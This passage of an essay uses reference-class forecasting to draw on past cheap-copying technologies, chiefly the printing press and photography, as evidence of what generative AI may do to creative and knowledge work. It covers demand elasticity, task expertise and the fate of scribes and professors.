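# Reference classes for forecasting how cheap reproduction changes creative and knowledge work

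## Past cases as evidence about cheap copying

Several times since the fifteenth century, a new technology has sharply cut the cost of copying, distributing or making texts, pictures and music. The printing press did this for books, the camera for portraits, and the phonograph and radio for musical performances. Online image libraries later did it for photographs, and the web for news. Economists and historians study what happened to the people who had made their living from this work. Forecasters use these episodes as evidence about the newest case, generative AI, software that produces text, images, audio and video on request.

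Photography is often cited as a precedent, but people draw opposite lessons from it. The first practical process, the daguerreotype, became public in France in 1839. The economist Alex Imas, in *Someday we will all be artists*, is fairly confident that AI will not replace artists because painters responded to the camera by no longer competing with it at likeness and going on to Impressionism, Cubism and abstraction. The psychologist Danny Oppenheimer, in *The Prompt Engineer Is the Artist of Our Age*, agrees that painters "weren't replaced; they were liberated". But *The Survivors' Pose*, an essay covering the same decades, argues that the Impressionists were a small minority, that most people who had made likenesses for a living dropped out of sight, and that art historians wrote about the ones who found something new to do. The photographer Alvin Greis, in Fstoppers' *How Photographers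 Made Themselves Replaceable*, adds that photography made illustrators and engravers obsolete and that photographers with predictable work are now in the same position.

The two camps largely agree on the facts, but one considers painting as a whole and the other a particular kind of painter. Imas grants that many portrait painters lost their livelihoods. In *The Work of Art in an Age of Mechanical Generation*, Frank (2021) holds that art absorbed photography, but that the camera wiped out a centuries-old trade in portrait miniatures, the small likenesses that people carried or wore. Woodbridge and O'Hare (2026), in *Dream Machine*, call those who feared the camera "locally right and structurally wrong". Emily Doucet rejects the comparison between photography and AI altogether in *Photography as historical analogy* (2026). Doucet argues that photography developed alongside older ways of making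 pictures without displacing them, and that people who make the comparison mostly want critics of AI to look fearful.

Much of the evidence in this argument is anecdotal, and some of the anecdotes are poor. Oppenheimer opens with the painter Paul Delaroche, who reportedly saw a daguerreotype and declared painting dead. Woodbridge and O'Hare think the remark is almost certainly apocryphal, since the earliest sourced version dates from 1873, thirty-four years after the supposed event. Even sound anecdotes, such as Monet's success, can mislead. *The outside view*, a textbook chapter on forecasting, describes an experiment in which Freymuth and Ronan (2004) asked people to choose between two treatments for an invented disease. One treatment was always described as working 50 per cent of the time. When the other worked 90 per cent of the time but came with a story about a patient who did badly,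 only 39 per cent of people chose it. When it worked 30 per cent of the time but came with a story about a patient who did well, 78 per cent chose it.

### The inside and the outside view

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described two approaches to forecasting in 1979. Forecasters who take the inside view study the details and likely course of the case at hand, while those who take the outside view set most of those details aside and look at how similar cases ended.

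Kahneman's own illustration comes from a team that was writing a school curriculum in Israel. Everyone on the team, including its curriculum expert, wrote down an estimate of between 18 and 30 months for the job. A few minutes later, someone asked the expert to think of comparable teams. The expert said that about 40 per cent of them had never finished, that none of the others had taken less than seven years, and that the present team was slightly below average. The team carried on and finished after eight years, and the curriculum was used little or not at all.

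Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to project management*, turned the outside view into a procedure for public works called reference class forecasting. It has three steps:

1. Choose a reference class, meaning a set of past cases broad enough for statistics and narrow enough to be comparable with the new one.
2. Collect the outcomes and arrange them as a distribution.
3. Place the new case in that distribution.

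The last step leaves room for judgment, and there is a formula for how much. Lovallo and Kahneman (2003), whose example *The outside view* reprints, imagine a film studio that expects a new film to sell $95 million of tickets when comparable films average $40 million. Suppose guesses of this sort have a correlation of 0.6 with actual sales. The forecaster should then start at the average and move six-tenths of the way towards the guess:

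40 + 0.6 × (95 − 40) = $73 million

The printed example gets $62 million by starting at the guess and moving six-tenths of the way towards the average. It should start at the average and move six-tenths of the way towards the guess. Under the printed version, a forecaster whose guesses were always right would have to replace them with the average. Under the corrected version, those guesses would stand, and the average would be used only when a guess was worthless.

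In Flyvbjerg's large database, rail projects overran their forecast costs by 44.7 per cent on average, with a standard deviation of 38.4, so a planner could see both the usual error and its spread. The printing press, photography, recorded music, stock images and web journalism make only five cases. If the outcome of interest occurred in two of them, the base rate (how often an outcome occurred in the class) is 40 per cent, and reclassifying one case moves it to 20 or 60. Counting the several occupations within each case gives more outcomes, but these add less than they seem to, because occupations that met the same machine in the same decades are not independent observations. Flyvbjerg also concedes two limits that matter a good deal for AI. A suitable class is harder to find when the technology is new and unfamiliar, and the outside view may miss outcomes more extreme than anything in the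 record.

### One event, many classes

Choosing the reference class is the hard step. A miniature painter in Boston in 1840 could be classed as a painter or as someone who sold small, exact likenesses to the middle class. Painting survived the camera, but within a generation almost nobody made a living painting such likenesses. A forecaster in 1840 would have reached very different conclusions about her prospects depending on which class they chose.

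The probability of an event can change with how one classifies it, which philosophers call the reference class problem. Frequentists face it because they define probability as how often something happens within a class, so they must specify the class. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that the rival interpretations each have a version of the problem, though it is usually thought to affect only frequentists. These include subjectivism, which defines probability as a person's degree of belief. If Hájek is right, a forecaster can't avoid the problem by relying on judgment instead of statistics, because they would still have to decide which facts about the case should count.

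There is no general way to choose a reference class, though some classes are easier to defend than others. Lovallo and Kahneman give the example of a chemical company planning to use a new processing technology in a plant for olefins, the raw material of many plastics. Plants of any kind that used a new process may be a better comparison than other olefin plants, because the newness of the process may affect the result more than the product does. Similarly, in creative work, which part of the work a machine made cheap may matter more than whether it made pictures or texts.

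### What became cheap

"Cheap reproduction" here means a large and lasting fall in the cost of copying a finished work, distributing a work to its audience, or making a new work.

| Technology | What became cheap |
|---|---|
| Printing press | Copying texts |
| Photography | Making likenesses; later also copying them |
| Recording and broadcasting | Copying performances; distributing them |
| Online stock images | Distributing photographs; with digital cameras, also making them |
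| The web, for newspapers | Distributing articles and advertisements |
| Generative AI | Making texts, images, audio and video |

The distinction matters because each change threatens different people. Cheap copying threatens people who copy by hand, while the original author may gain readers. Cheap distribution lets performers and writers reach a larger audience, but it does the same for their distant rivals. Cheap making adds new works that compete with the author's own. What happened to scribes after the printing press is therefore fairly weak evidence about what will happen to novelists after language models. The novelists of the scribes' time are not a much better guide, because the press copied books but did not write them.

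Several of the cases mix the three. A daguerreotype was a single plate with no negative, so early photography made a first portrait cheap but did little to make copies cheaper. Paper prints from negatives later lowered the cost of copies. Photography as a precedent therefore includes at least two changes in cost, some years apart.

### Counting what happened to an occupation

Words like "destroyed" and "transformed" are too vague for counting cases. Here, an occupation counts as eliminated if its headcount fell by at least 80 per cent within forty years, and as shrunk if it fell clearly but by less than that. It counts as expanded if its headcount grew faster than the workforce as a whole. An occupation that held steady, or grew more slowly than the workforce, gets none of these labels. The thresholds are conventions, and a trade that lost 78 per cent of its members fared about as badly as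 one that lost 82 per cent.

Suppose the members of a trade are spread evenly over careers of forty years, roughly a working life, and recruitment stops. After thirty-two years, four-fifths of them have retired. The trade now counts as eliminated, even if nobody in it lost a job. How much elimination harms a trade's members depends on how fast it comes and on what else they can do.

Headcount also leaves out pay. An occupation is tiered if pay or sales moved towards the top while the middle lost. For example, 100 musicians might each earn $30,000 a year. Some years later, ten of them earn $210,000 and the other ninety earn $10,000. Headcount and average pay have not changed, but the typical musician has lost two-thirds of their income. Tiering can occur whether headcount rises or falls, so it needs its own measure.

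All of these labels depend on how broadly one defines the occupation. "Miniature painter" was eliminated, while "maker of portraits" expanded. Woodbridge and O'Hare put the number of Parisians living from photography and its supplies at about 33,000 by 1861. Imas also counts film and music, and says that more people now make a living as artists than ever before. *AI and the Economy* (2026) considers all employment and finds that technology has often destroyed specific jobs without permanently reducing total demand for labour. These claims can all be true, but a fifty-year-old miniaturist got little from the growth of other arts or from continued demand for labour elsewhere. She gained from the growth in photography only if she could get work in a studio, as some miniaturists did by colouring prints.

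Individual careers are more ambiguous evidence than either side tends to admit. *The Survivors' Pose* presents Sarah Goodridge, a Boston miniaturist who stopped painting in 1851, as typical of the people the camera displaced. But by the essay's own account, her eyesight had begun to fail the year before, so she might have stopped anyway. Phil Tippett, a master of stop-motion animation, saw a digital test for *Jurassic Park* in 1992 and said, "I think I'm extinct." Woodbridge and O'Hare report that his craft ended with the film, but that his studio moved into digital animation and was still operating in 2026.

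A fall in headcount after a new technology arrives may also have another cause, such as a recession or a change of fashion. To account for this, economists often use difference-in-differences, which compares the change in an affected group with the change over the same period in an unaffected one. Suppose an image generator appears and monthly job posts for illustrators on a freelance website fall from 1,000 to 700, while posts for work the generator cannot do fall from 1,000 to 900. The estimated effect is the first fall (300) minus the second (100), or 200 fewer posts a month.

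The estimate assumes that, without the generator, both kinds of post would have fallen by the same amount. It also assumes that the generator did not affect the comparison group. If a client drops an illustrator and spends the money on a video editor, illustration posts fall and video editing posts rise, so the subtraction counts the same decision twice.

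## How a fall in cost changes the number of jobs

If a machine lets one worker do the work of two, a trade needs half as many workers, unless its customers buy more. The French economist Jean-Baptiste Say, in *A Treatise on Political Economy* (first published in 1803), applied this to the printing press. He reckoned that one printer did the work of 200 copyists, so 199 of every 200 copyists lost their jobs. But books then became so cheap and sold so well that printers soon outnumbered the old copyists. Counting papermakers, bookbinders, booksellers and others, Say thought the book trade probably employed 100 times as many people as it had before printing.

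These numbers are Say's guesses, but if each printer did the work of 200 copyists, people would have to buy more than 200 times as many books before there could be more printers than there had been copyists.

### The elasticity condition

The price elasticity of demand is the percentage by which the quantity bought rises when the price falls by one per cent. To see how it affects jobs, suppose that labour is the only cost of a product, that wages stay the same, and that competition keeps the price equal to the cost. Call the hours of labour in each unit *a*. If we measure the price in hours of wages, the price is also *a*. With a constant elasticity *e*, buyers want

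quantity = k × a⁻ᵉ

where *k* is a constant that reflects the size of the market. Employment is the labour in each unit times the number of units:

employment = a × k × a⁻ᵉ = k × a¹⁻ᵉ

When *a* falls, employment therefore rises if the elasticity is above 1 and falls if it is below 1. Suppose a new machine halves the labour in each unit. At an elasticity of 0.5, people buy 41 per cent more, which is not enough to offset the labour saved, so employment falls by 29 per cent. At an elasticity of 1.5, they buy 183 per cent more and employment rises by 41 per cent.

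Jobs increase only if people spend more in total on the product after it becomes cheaper. Wages are the only cost here, so workers earn everything buyers spend.

Faster improvement in technology makes the effect on employment larger but does not change its direction. If the labour needed per unit falls by 90 per cent instead of by half, employment falls by 68 per cent at the lower elasticity and more than triples at the higher one.

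### Two occupations in one product

Most products need several kinds of work, and a machine may make only one of them cheaper. Suppose copying accounts for 80 per cent of the price of a book, and a new machine cuts the labour of copying by 90 per cent. For a book that cost $100, copying falls from $80 to $8 while everything else still costs $20. The book now costs $28, a fall of 72 per cent.

| Elasticity | Copies sold | Copying labour | Other labour needed for each copy |
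|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.9 times as many | Down 81 per cent | 1.9 times as much |
| 1.5 | 6.7 times as many | Down 33 per cent | 6.7 times as much |
| 2.0 | 12.8 times as many | Up 28 per cent | 12.8 times as much |

At an elasticity of 1.5, binders and carriers have almost seven times as much work, while copying work falls by a third. Binding is a complement to copying, meaning it becomes more valuable when copying becomes cheaper. The number of copyists falls unless the elasticity is above about 1.8, because copying became 90 per cent cheaper but the price buyers paid fell by only 72 per cent.

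An early rise in employment can also mislead forecasters. At the same elasticity of 1.5, a machine that only halved the labour of copying would raise employment in copying by about 8 per cent. But as the machine improved further, copying would become a small part of the price, and making it cheaper still would add too few sales to offset the labour saved.

Authors don't fit in either column because they write a book once, however many copies it sells, so their work grows with the number of titles. Suppose a publisher sells 500 copies each of 100 titles, and total sales then rise 6.7-fold. The publisher might sell 500 copies each of 670 titles, which would need far more writing. Or it might sell 3,350 copies each of the same 100 titles, which would need no more writing, though authors paid a royalty on each copy would earn more. The extra sales could also go mostly to a few favourites, as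 in the economist Sherwin Rosen's model of superstars. We can't tell which of these will happen from the elasticity of demand for books.

### Demand that runs out

The elasticity of demand, treated as constant so far, fell over time in three American industries. Bessen (2017), in *Automation and Jobs*, found this by putting together long records of output, labour and prices. The records begin in the early nineteenth century for cotton textiles, in 1860 for steel and in 1910 for cars. Bessen measured output in yards of cloth, tons of steel and numbers of vehicles.

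Output per hour grew in all three industries, by 2.9 per cent a year in textiles, 2.4 per cent in steel and 1.4 per cent in cars. Employment rose for decades and then fell. During the nineteenth century, the hourly output of cotton workers rose nearly 30-fold, but consumption of cotton cloth rose 100-fold, so the industry hired more of them. Between 1950 and 2011, the number of production workers fell from 350,000 to 16,000 in cotton and synthetic textiles, and from 550,000 to 100,000 in steel. Bessen's estimates of the elasticity at each end of the records are:

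| Industry | Early elasticity | Late elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| Cotton textiles | 2.13 (1810) | 0.02 (1995) |
| Steel | 3.49 (1860) | 0.16 (1982) |
| Cars | 6.77 (1910) | 0.15 (2007) |

Bessen's explanation is that people have many possible uses for a product and buy it for each use that is worth more to them than the price. In a shorter account, also called *Automation and jobs*, Bessen uses clothing as an example. In the early nineteenth century, the average adult had one set of clothes, so there was a lot of unmet demand for cloth. By the middle of the twentieth century, most people had full closets, so further price cuts increased sales only a little.

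If the values of the different uses follow an exponential distribution, in which low values are common and high ones rare, the share of uses worth more than the price is exp(−*p*), where *p* is the price as a multiple of the average value of a use. The elasticity then equals *p*. If price is again proportional to labour, employment is proportional to *p* × exp(−*p*). When the price falls from 4 to 1, employment rises fivefold. When it falls by the same proportion again, from 1 to 0.25, employment drops by 47 per cent. Bessen proves that the elasticity also passes from above 1 to below 1 as the price falls under normal, lognormal and uniform distributions.

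The fitted curves follow actual consumption closely. As a check, Bessen replaced productivity with the calendar year in a simpler version of the analysis. The predictions were almost the same for textiles and steel (correlations of 0.97 and 0.99) and fairly similar for cars (0.75). Bessen takes this as a sign that sudden changes in demand did not distort the results. But it also makes the close fit weaker evidence than it seems, because anything else that changed steadily over those years might fit the textile and steel records about as well as productivity does.

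The model also does not explain all of the job losses. It accounts for 71 per cent of those in textiles between 1950 and 2011, but only 35 per cent of those after 1995, when Americans began to buy more clothes sewn abroad from foreign cloth. The textile workforce fell by 87 per cent between 1995 and 2011, enough to count as eliminated, and most of that decline had causes other than technology and satisfied demand.

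Bessen ran a separate test on a larger set of 227 industries, using data from 1984 to 2007. He expected computers to reduce employment more in manufacturing than elsewhere because he assumed that demand for manufactured goods was closer to being satisfied. Average computer use was associated with a loss of about 3 per cent of jobs a year in manufacturing and a gain of about 1 per cent a year elsewhere. When he allowed for fixed differences between industries, the gain outside manufacturing became a loss, but the loss in manufacturing was still significantly larger.

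The totals may also overstate how much workers gained from the growth in textile jobs. Families had made much of their cloth at home, so some of the new factory jobs replaced work that nobody had counted as employment. Acemoglu and Johnson (2024) object that the long view ignores workers' struggles to get a fair share of the gains from new machinery, citing cotton workers in the early Industrial Revolution. Say was more optimistic, writing that most of the spinners who smashed spinning machines in Normandy in 1789 eventually found work in the new mills, though he gave no figures.

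Bessen's results suggest that forecasts for creative work should consider how much more people would buy if prices fell. A family with no portraits may buy several once they become cheap, while a company that already has all the photographs it needs for its website may just spend less.

All of this assumes that each unit still needs some human labour. Bessen (2018) points out in *AI and Jobs* that if a machine does the whole job, higher demand for the product creates no work in that occupation. Bessen expected AI to mostly automate parts of jobs, not whole ones, over the following 10 or 20 years, and limited the argument to that period.

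### Which tasks the machine takes over

When a machine takes over only part of a job, the effect on workers depends partly on whether that part was easy or hard. *Expertise* (Autor and Thompson, 2025) starts with two occupations that computers changed a great deal, accounting clerks and inventory clerks. Both did a lot of routine work that computers could take over. Between 1980 and 2018, the number of accounting clerks in the United States fell from 1.62 million to 1.11 million, while their average hourly pay, adjusted for inflation, rose from $13.07 to $18.17. Over the same period, the number of inventory clerks rose from 538,000 to 1.48 million, and their pay fell from $14.30 to $12.43.

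Autor and Thompson's explanation is that computers removed the easier part of the accounting clerks' work, such as basic bookkeeping, and left the problems that took more training to solve. Fewer people could do the remaining work, so those who could were better paid. Inventory clerks lost the harder part of their work, such as checking prices, and kept counting, stocking and weighing. Many more people could do those tasks, and as they entered the occupation, pay fell.

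To test this, Autor and Thompson compared official descriptions of the tasks in 303 occupations from 1977 and 2018. They used a language model's numerical representations of text to match tasks whose wording had changed, so they could identify the tasks that had disappeared and those that were new. They then scored the expertise in each task by how rare and specialised its words were. For example, the 1977 list for proofreaders includes placing proof and copy side by side on a reading board, which gets a very low score. Proofreaders lost simple tasks like this, so their average score rose.

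With the number of tasks held constant, a rise of a tenth of a standard deviation in an occupation's expertise over a decade predicted about 1.8 per cent more pay and 5.1 per cent fewer jobs. Occupations with 10 per cent more tasks gained about 3.3 per cent in pay and 14 per cent in jobs. So when a machine takes over expert tasks, it pushes employment up because more people can do the work, but also pushes it down because there is less work to do.

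These effects are real but small compared with everything else that affected the occupations. On its own, the change in expertise explains about 3.5 per cent of the variation in pay growth and 2.3 per cent of the variation in job growth. The scoring is also rough. For example, chief executives get low scores because of vague phrases like "improve efficiency".

To get closer to cause and effect, Autor and Thompson worked out how each job's expertise would have changed if it had lost all the routine tasks it had in 1977. Pay later rose in jobs where this calculation predicted more expertise and fell where it predicted less. The expected effect on employment appeared only when they left out four occupations in which employment had collapsed: telephone operators, office machine operators, and two groups of machine operators in textiles and metalworking. They excluded these because their model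 assumes that every job keeps some tasks that machines can't do. The exclusion is a serious gap for a forecast about copying technologies, since scribes may have had more in common with telephone operators than with accounting clerks.

Autor and Thompson also disagree with Bessen about why jobs disappear. They assume that demand is always elastic, so they attribute the fall in the number of accounting clerks to fewer people qualifying for the work. They acknowledge that businesses may instead have had all the accounting they wanted. The rise in clerks' pay fits their explanation better, because satisfied demand alone would not raise pay. But average pay also rises if the least skilled clerks leave and nobody else gets a raise, and the data are not precise enough to show which happened.

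*Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson, 2026) applies the same reasoning to AI and argues that which tasks it automates matters as well as how many. For earlier technologies, the theory would predict that a camera, which takes over the hardest part of a portrait painter's work, brings in more portrait makers at lower pay. A typewriter takes over only one of the easiest parts of a novelist's work, writing out a clean copy by hand.

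However, the theory can't explain tiering. In the model, everyone who qualifies for an occupation is equally productive and earns the same wage, so no pay gap can open between the top and the middle.

### Prices, quality and attention

The elasticity condition assumes that sellers pass on the whole saving. Say noticed that if the price stays the same, the producer keeps the gain. Nobody then buys more, and a machine that halves the labour in each unit also halves employment, whatever the elasticity. If sellers pass on half the saving, the price falls by 25 per cent. At an elasticity of 1.5, employment then falls by 23 per cent, whereas it would have risen by 41 per cent if they had passed on the full saving. A seller with market power may still cut the price in proportion to costs, if it adds the same percentage to them before and after. In textiles and steel, Bessen found that prices relative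 to wages mostly did fall in line with labour. Copyright owners face less direct competition than steel mills, so we can't assume the same for books or recordings.

Quality can change at the same time as price. Bessen's records count a 1910 car and a 2007 car as one vehicle each, so they understate the growth in what buyers received. Say observed that machines printed patterns on cloth more regularly than any painter could, which gave buyers a reason besides price to choose printed cloth. If the cheap version is worse, some customers may keep paying for the old one.

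A new product can also take customers from an old one whose own costs have not changed. American production of carriages, buggies and sulkies fell from 538,000 in 1914 to 34,000 in 1921 as people bought cars. Demand for cars was very elastic, which created many jobs, but in a different industry. Some of the new work may also be of a kind that did not exist before. *What Makes New Work Different from More Work?* (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2026) finds that such work creates new areas of expertise that command higher pay. The elasticity condition leaves out new kinds of work because it keeps the list of occupations fixed.

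The formula's largest omission for texts, pictures and music may be attention. In the formula, the quantity bought grows without limit as the price approaches zero, but someone who reads for an hour a day can't read ten times as many articles when they become free. Attention is a tighter limit than closet space is for clothes, because time spent on one song is unavailable for every other song, film or book. New works may therefore take much of their audience from existing ones.

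A fall in cost can lead to dilution, a fall in revenue per work that happens when the number of works grows faster than spending. Suppose listeners spend $10 million a year on 10,000 songs, or $1,000 a song. Recording then becomes cheaper, the number of songs rises to 50,000, and spending rises to $15 million. At a fixed wage, 50 per cent more spending would pay for 50 per cent more jobs. But musicians who release their own songs have no fixed wage, and the average song now earns $300.

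## How the printing press replaced hand copying

A scribe who copied a book twice did all the work twice. A printer had to set every page in metal type before selling anything, but could then make hundreds of copies with little extra labour. Suppose a scribe takes 100 days to copy a book, while a printer takes 200 days to set the type and half a day to print each copy. The scribe finishes the first two copies sooner, but the printer is ahead by the third. For 300 copies, the printer needs 350 days, or a little over one day per copy.

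The press therefore suited texts that many people wanted in the same form, but not letters or contracts. The Church was an ideal customer because every priest in a diocese needed the same missal, the book with the words of the Mass, and scribes made mistakes. History of Knowledge's *Learning from Early Printed Books* (2019) describes an abbot who ordered 500 copies of a missal from a Bamberg printer in 1481. Peter Drach, a printer in Speyer, supplied dioceses from Basel to Wrocław, often with at least 400 copies at a time. Religious communities ran only about twenty presses in these decades and bought most of their books from lay printers.

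Advance orders mattered because printers paid for a whole print run before they knew whether it would sell. *The Economic Origins of Modern Science* (Dittmar, 2019) notes that Italian printers oversupplied the market with classical and other humanist texts and had a crisis of overproduction in 1472.

### Prices and output

Printing took far less labour than hand copying. According to Quillette's *From Incunables to iPhones* (2023), three men in the 1470s could print 300 copies of a book in three months, while a scribe would have needed three lifetimes. If a working life lasts forty years, copying by hand took about 160 times as much labour, close to Say's guess of 200. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in book production* cites an estimate of about 340.

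At first, book prices fell much less than the cost of copying the text, because copying by hand made up only about two-thirds of the cost of a manuscript. *Information Technology and Economic Change* (Dittmar, 2011) estimates that book prices fell by two-thirds between 1450 and 1500, roughly what would happen if copying became almost free and other costs stayed the same.

Book prices kept falling for over a century. Jeremiah Dittmar and Skipper Seabold report in LSE Business Review that prices fell by 2.4 per cent a year, or about 90 per cent in a hundred years. Part of this came from changes in the books, such as their format and illustrations. For books with the same content and physical features, prices fell by 1.7 per cent a year. When another printing firm entered a city, competition lowered book prices there by 25 per cent.

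About half of the prices behind the long-run trend come from one book buyer, Hernando Colón, a son of Christopher Columbus. He bought books in 41 European cities between 1512 and 1539 and recorded each book's price and the local exchange rate. Evidence for the first decades of printing is more limited.

*Charting the "Rise of the West"* (Buringh and Van Zanden, 2009) estimates how many books Western Europe produced from the sixth century to the eighteenth. From its figures, AI Impacts calculated that production doubled every 104 years before the press and every 43 years after it. The manuscript figures are especially uncertain because they start from surviving books and apply many corrections for what is missing. The figures for printed books come from counting titles in library catalogues and multiplying by assumed print runs.

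These numbers cast doubt on Say's claim that printers soon outnumbered the old copyists. Output would have had to rise 160-fold for that to happen, which would take about three centuries at one doubling every 43 years.

The elasticity condition also suggests that employment in copying fell. If writing was two-thirds of the price and nothing else became cheaper, demand would have needed an elasticity of about 4.7 to keep that employment steady. Nobody has measured the elasticity for the fifteenth century, but Buringh and Van Zanden assumed 1.4 when they estimated literacy, according to Our World in Data, which republished their series. At 1.4, lower prices alone would have left 97 per cent fewer people making copies. Population growth and the spread of literacy would have offset some of this loss. Say could still be right about the book trade as a whole, which includes papermakers and binders.

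### Manuscripts after Gutenberg

Hand copying kept growing for at least fifteen years after Gutenberg began to print. The best evidence comes from manuscripts that scribes dated, of which about 10,400 survive from the fifteenth century. History of Information's *From About 1440–1470 the Production of Manuscript Books Increased* reprints totals that Paul Needham, a historian of early printing, published in 2009. Some of them are:

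| Years | Surviving dated manuscripts |
|---|---|
| 1426–30 | 361 |
| 1436–40 | 583 |
| 1446–50 | 688 |
| 1456–60 | 949 |
| 1466–70 | 1,035 |
| 1471–75 | 800 |
| 1476–80 | 531 |
| 1481–85 | 389 |
| 1486–90 | 309 |

The total fell by 70 per cent in the twenty years after the peak. The delay makes sense because the first printers produced so little. Only about 325 to 350 editions survive from the early 1450s to the end of 1469. Printers then brought out more than 400 in the next two years and nearly 800 in the two years after that. Until then, cheaper paper and, in Austria and southern Germany, monastic reform had, among other things, been pushing the number of manuscripts up. A forecaster in 1468 would have seen hand copying thriving after printing had arrived, and might well have concluded that the two could coexist.

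Needham's series is good evidence about manuscripts, but it doesn't measure the number of scribes. It leaves out all lost and undated manuscripts. If scribes became less likely to date their manuscripts, the series would fall even with no drop in copying.

Many of the copyists were also not professionals. People increasingly wrote out books for their own use. About 250 handwritten copies of one Latin-German dictionary are known, many of them made by students. When a student bought a printed dictionary instead, the number of manuscripts fell but nobody lost a job. Paid copying could therefore have fallen by less than 70 per cent, or by more if students kept copying after paying customers had stopped ordering manuscripts.

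### What scribes did next

Some scribes found work on printed books. Early printers often left the decoration to be added by hand. Buyers paid rubricators to add red and blue initials and headings, and richer buyers paid illuminators to paint ornaments and pictures. Needham, in *Book Production on Paper and Vellum in the fourteenth and fifteenth centuries*, describes copies of the Gutenberg Bible on ordinary paper with expensive illumination. Some buyers of the more expensive copies on vellum (prepared animal skin) settled for the cheaper red and blue lettering. Dittmar's 2011 article lists illuminators among the trades that printing presses attracted to a city.

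Some scribes made luxury manuscripts, sometimes by copying printed books. Raphael de Marcatellis, an abbot in Ghent, commissioned a large collection of vellum manuscripts, and scribes in Bruges copied many of the texts from printed editions.

This market was small, and printers competed for it too. In the 1490s, the Paris publisher Antoine Vérard sold printed books on vellum meant to rival commissioned manuscripts. Demand for vellum was also shrinking. Peter Schöffer, a printer in Mainz, published the same Roman law textbook three times. All 32 surviving copies of the 1468 edition appear to be on vellum, compared with 4 of the 34 known copies from 1472 and none of the 63 from 1476. Price helps explain the decline. In Drach's accounts for two missals, a copy on vellum cost 20 gulden and a copy on paper cost 5.

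Schöffer had been a copyist in Paris before he joined Gutenberg, so at least one scribe did very well from printing. But we can't infer from his career alone how many others made the same move.

Legal and office writing was the most obvious work left for scribes, since most such documents need only one or two copies. Even here, printers took over the repetitive part. In 1454 and 1455, they produced large numbers of a papal indulgence, a certificate that scribes had been writing out by hand. Pay records suggest that other clerical work remained in demand. Dittmar finds that bank clerks in Italy earned 99 per cent as much as skilled building workers at the start of the fifteenth century, 70 per cent in the quarter-century before printing spread, and 90 per cent in the quarter-century after. These averages come from only 137 annual salaries across two centuries, and they don't show how many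 clerks there were or whether any of them had once copied books.

### How hard scribes fought the press

There is little evidence for the fierce resistance by scribes described in popular accounts. In the clearest case, scribes and illuminators in Genoa asked the city council on 12 May 1472 to stop German printers from producing breviaries, missals, books of hours and grammars. History of Information's *Scribes in Genoa Attempt to Block Competition from Printers* notes that the workshop of Bartolomeo Lupoto, a local bookseller, specialised in these books. The press also had its greatest advantage in standard texts like these. Lupoto soon began selling printed books with hand decoration.

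In Venice, the cleric Filippo de Strata wrote to the doge that printers were corrupting morals. According to History of Information, his real grievance was probably price, and the authorities took no notice. Hicks (2025) enlarges the story in *Benedictine monks versus Gutenberg*, quoting lines that appear to come from Filippo's letter but presenting them as a petition from the Benedictines, who "lobbied the authorities" to control the press.

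The most famous defence of hand copying came from Johannes Trithemius, the Benedictine abbot of Sponheim. In a 1494 tract, he urged monks to copy even printed books onto vellum, arguing that vellum could last a thousand years while a paper book was unlikely to last two hundred. He had the tract printed, and all 35 known copies are on paper. The same small press in Mainz published thirteen more of his works over about seven years.

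Paris got its first press in 1470, three years after Rome, one year after Venice and one year before Florence and Milan. The scribes' guild in Paris is often said to have kept printing out for twenty years, but if it caused any delay, the delay was no longer than in cities where nobody blames the scribes.

Scribes had few legal means of stopping printers because, as Dittmar and Seabold note, printing fell outside guild regulation. Rulers who intervened were mostly worried about content. In 1485, the archbishop of Mainz set penalties for printing German translations without his scholars' approval, which did not protect copyists.

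### Why Ottoman Muslims began printing so late

The Ottoman Empire seems to offer a stronger case of resistance. Titleman's *The Ottoman Jewish Printing Press in Istanbul Alongside Turkish‑Muslim Print* dates the first Turkish-Muslim printing house to 1727, more than 270 years after Gutenberg's first books. By then, Jewish and Christian printers had worked in Istanbul for about two centuries, according to Ayers's *Early Muslim Printing*.

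Schwartz argues that the surviving sources do not support the traditional account that two Ottoman sultans banned printing (quoted in Marginal Revolution, *Did Ottoman Sultans ban print?*, 2023). *Did Ottoman Sultans Ban Print?* (Schwartz, 2017) traces the story to a rumour in early modern Europe, which Ottoman writers picked up in the nineteenth century and historians then repeated as fact. Schwartz also thinks scholars keep asking why the Ottomans did not print because they still expect print to revolutionise any society it reaches.

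Titleman lists three other explanations: opposition from scribes, a lack of demand for printed texts, and the difficulty of printing Arabic script, whose letters change shape according to their place in a word. According to a History on the Net podcast, thousands of calligraphers also kept handwritten books cheap.

Difficult type and cheap calligraphers would both have made printing less attractive, but probably not by enough. If calligraphers in the example of the scribe and the printer cost a fifth as much, and Arabic type took twice as long to set, the printer would need to sell 21 copies to come out ahead, instead of three. That is still far below the 300 to 600 copies that EHNE, an encyclopedia of European history, gives as the usual print run before 1500. These explanations therefore work only if very few people wanted the same book, or if something kept printers from printing the books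 that many people wanted.

Some evidence supports the second possibility. Ayers writes that Ottoman Muslims were not allowed to print religious texts in Arabic script until after 1800. Religious texts had given European printers some of their safest orders, so a ban on these alone could have held back the whole trade. The ban would also have protected scribes, whether or not they had asked for it.

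### Professors' pay

Scholars gained from the press even though few made money from books. Printers freely pirated each other's editions, and witnesses in Venice in 1496 described rivals stealing proofs from the workshop to publish first. A few authors, such as Erasmus and Luther, became famous across Europe, but most could not live on sales.

Universities and rulers paid scholars instead. Dittmar collected data on about 7,000 annual salaries from seven Italian universities. The median professor earned slightly less than a skilled building worker in the quarter-century before printing spread in Italy, but about twice as much by the second quarter of the sixteenth century.

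Pay rose most in the sciences, which here include medicine. Before 1475, science professors earned 2.1 times a skilled wage on average and other professors earned 1.8 times. Between 1475 and 1599, the averages were 3.9 and 2.9. Dittmar argues that cheap books gave scholars more ideas to work with and spread their reputations, so employers competed harder for them. Individual records fit this account. In Italy, a professor's salary rose by over 60 per cent with each additional scientific or mathematical publication, and at German-speaking universities it rose by 22 per cent. However, most professors published nothing, and few of those who published have salary records from both before and after.

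The general rise in professors' pay is harder to attribute to the press, because printing reached the Italian university cities within a few years, leaving no similar group of universities without it for comparison. Dittmar uses difference-in-differences to compare science professors with others at the same university. The pay gap between them widened by about a quarter after 1475 and had not clearly been widening before. This is fairly good evidence that something raised the value of science at that time, and printing is a plausible candidate. But we can't use this method to learn why other professors' pay rose too.

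In the quarter-century before printing spread, a professor at the 90th percentile earned 5.3 times as much as the median professor. By the last quarter of the sixteenth century, the ratio had fallen to 3.4, so the gains did not go mainly to the highest earners.

### What happened to each occupation

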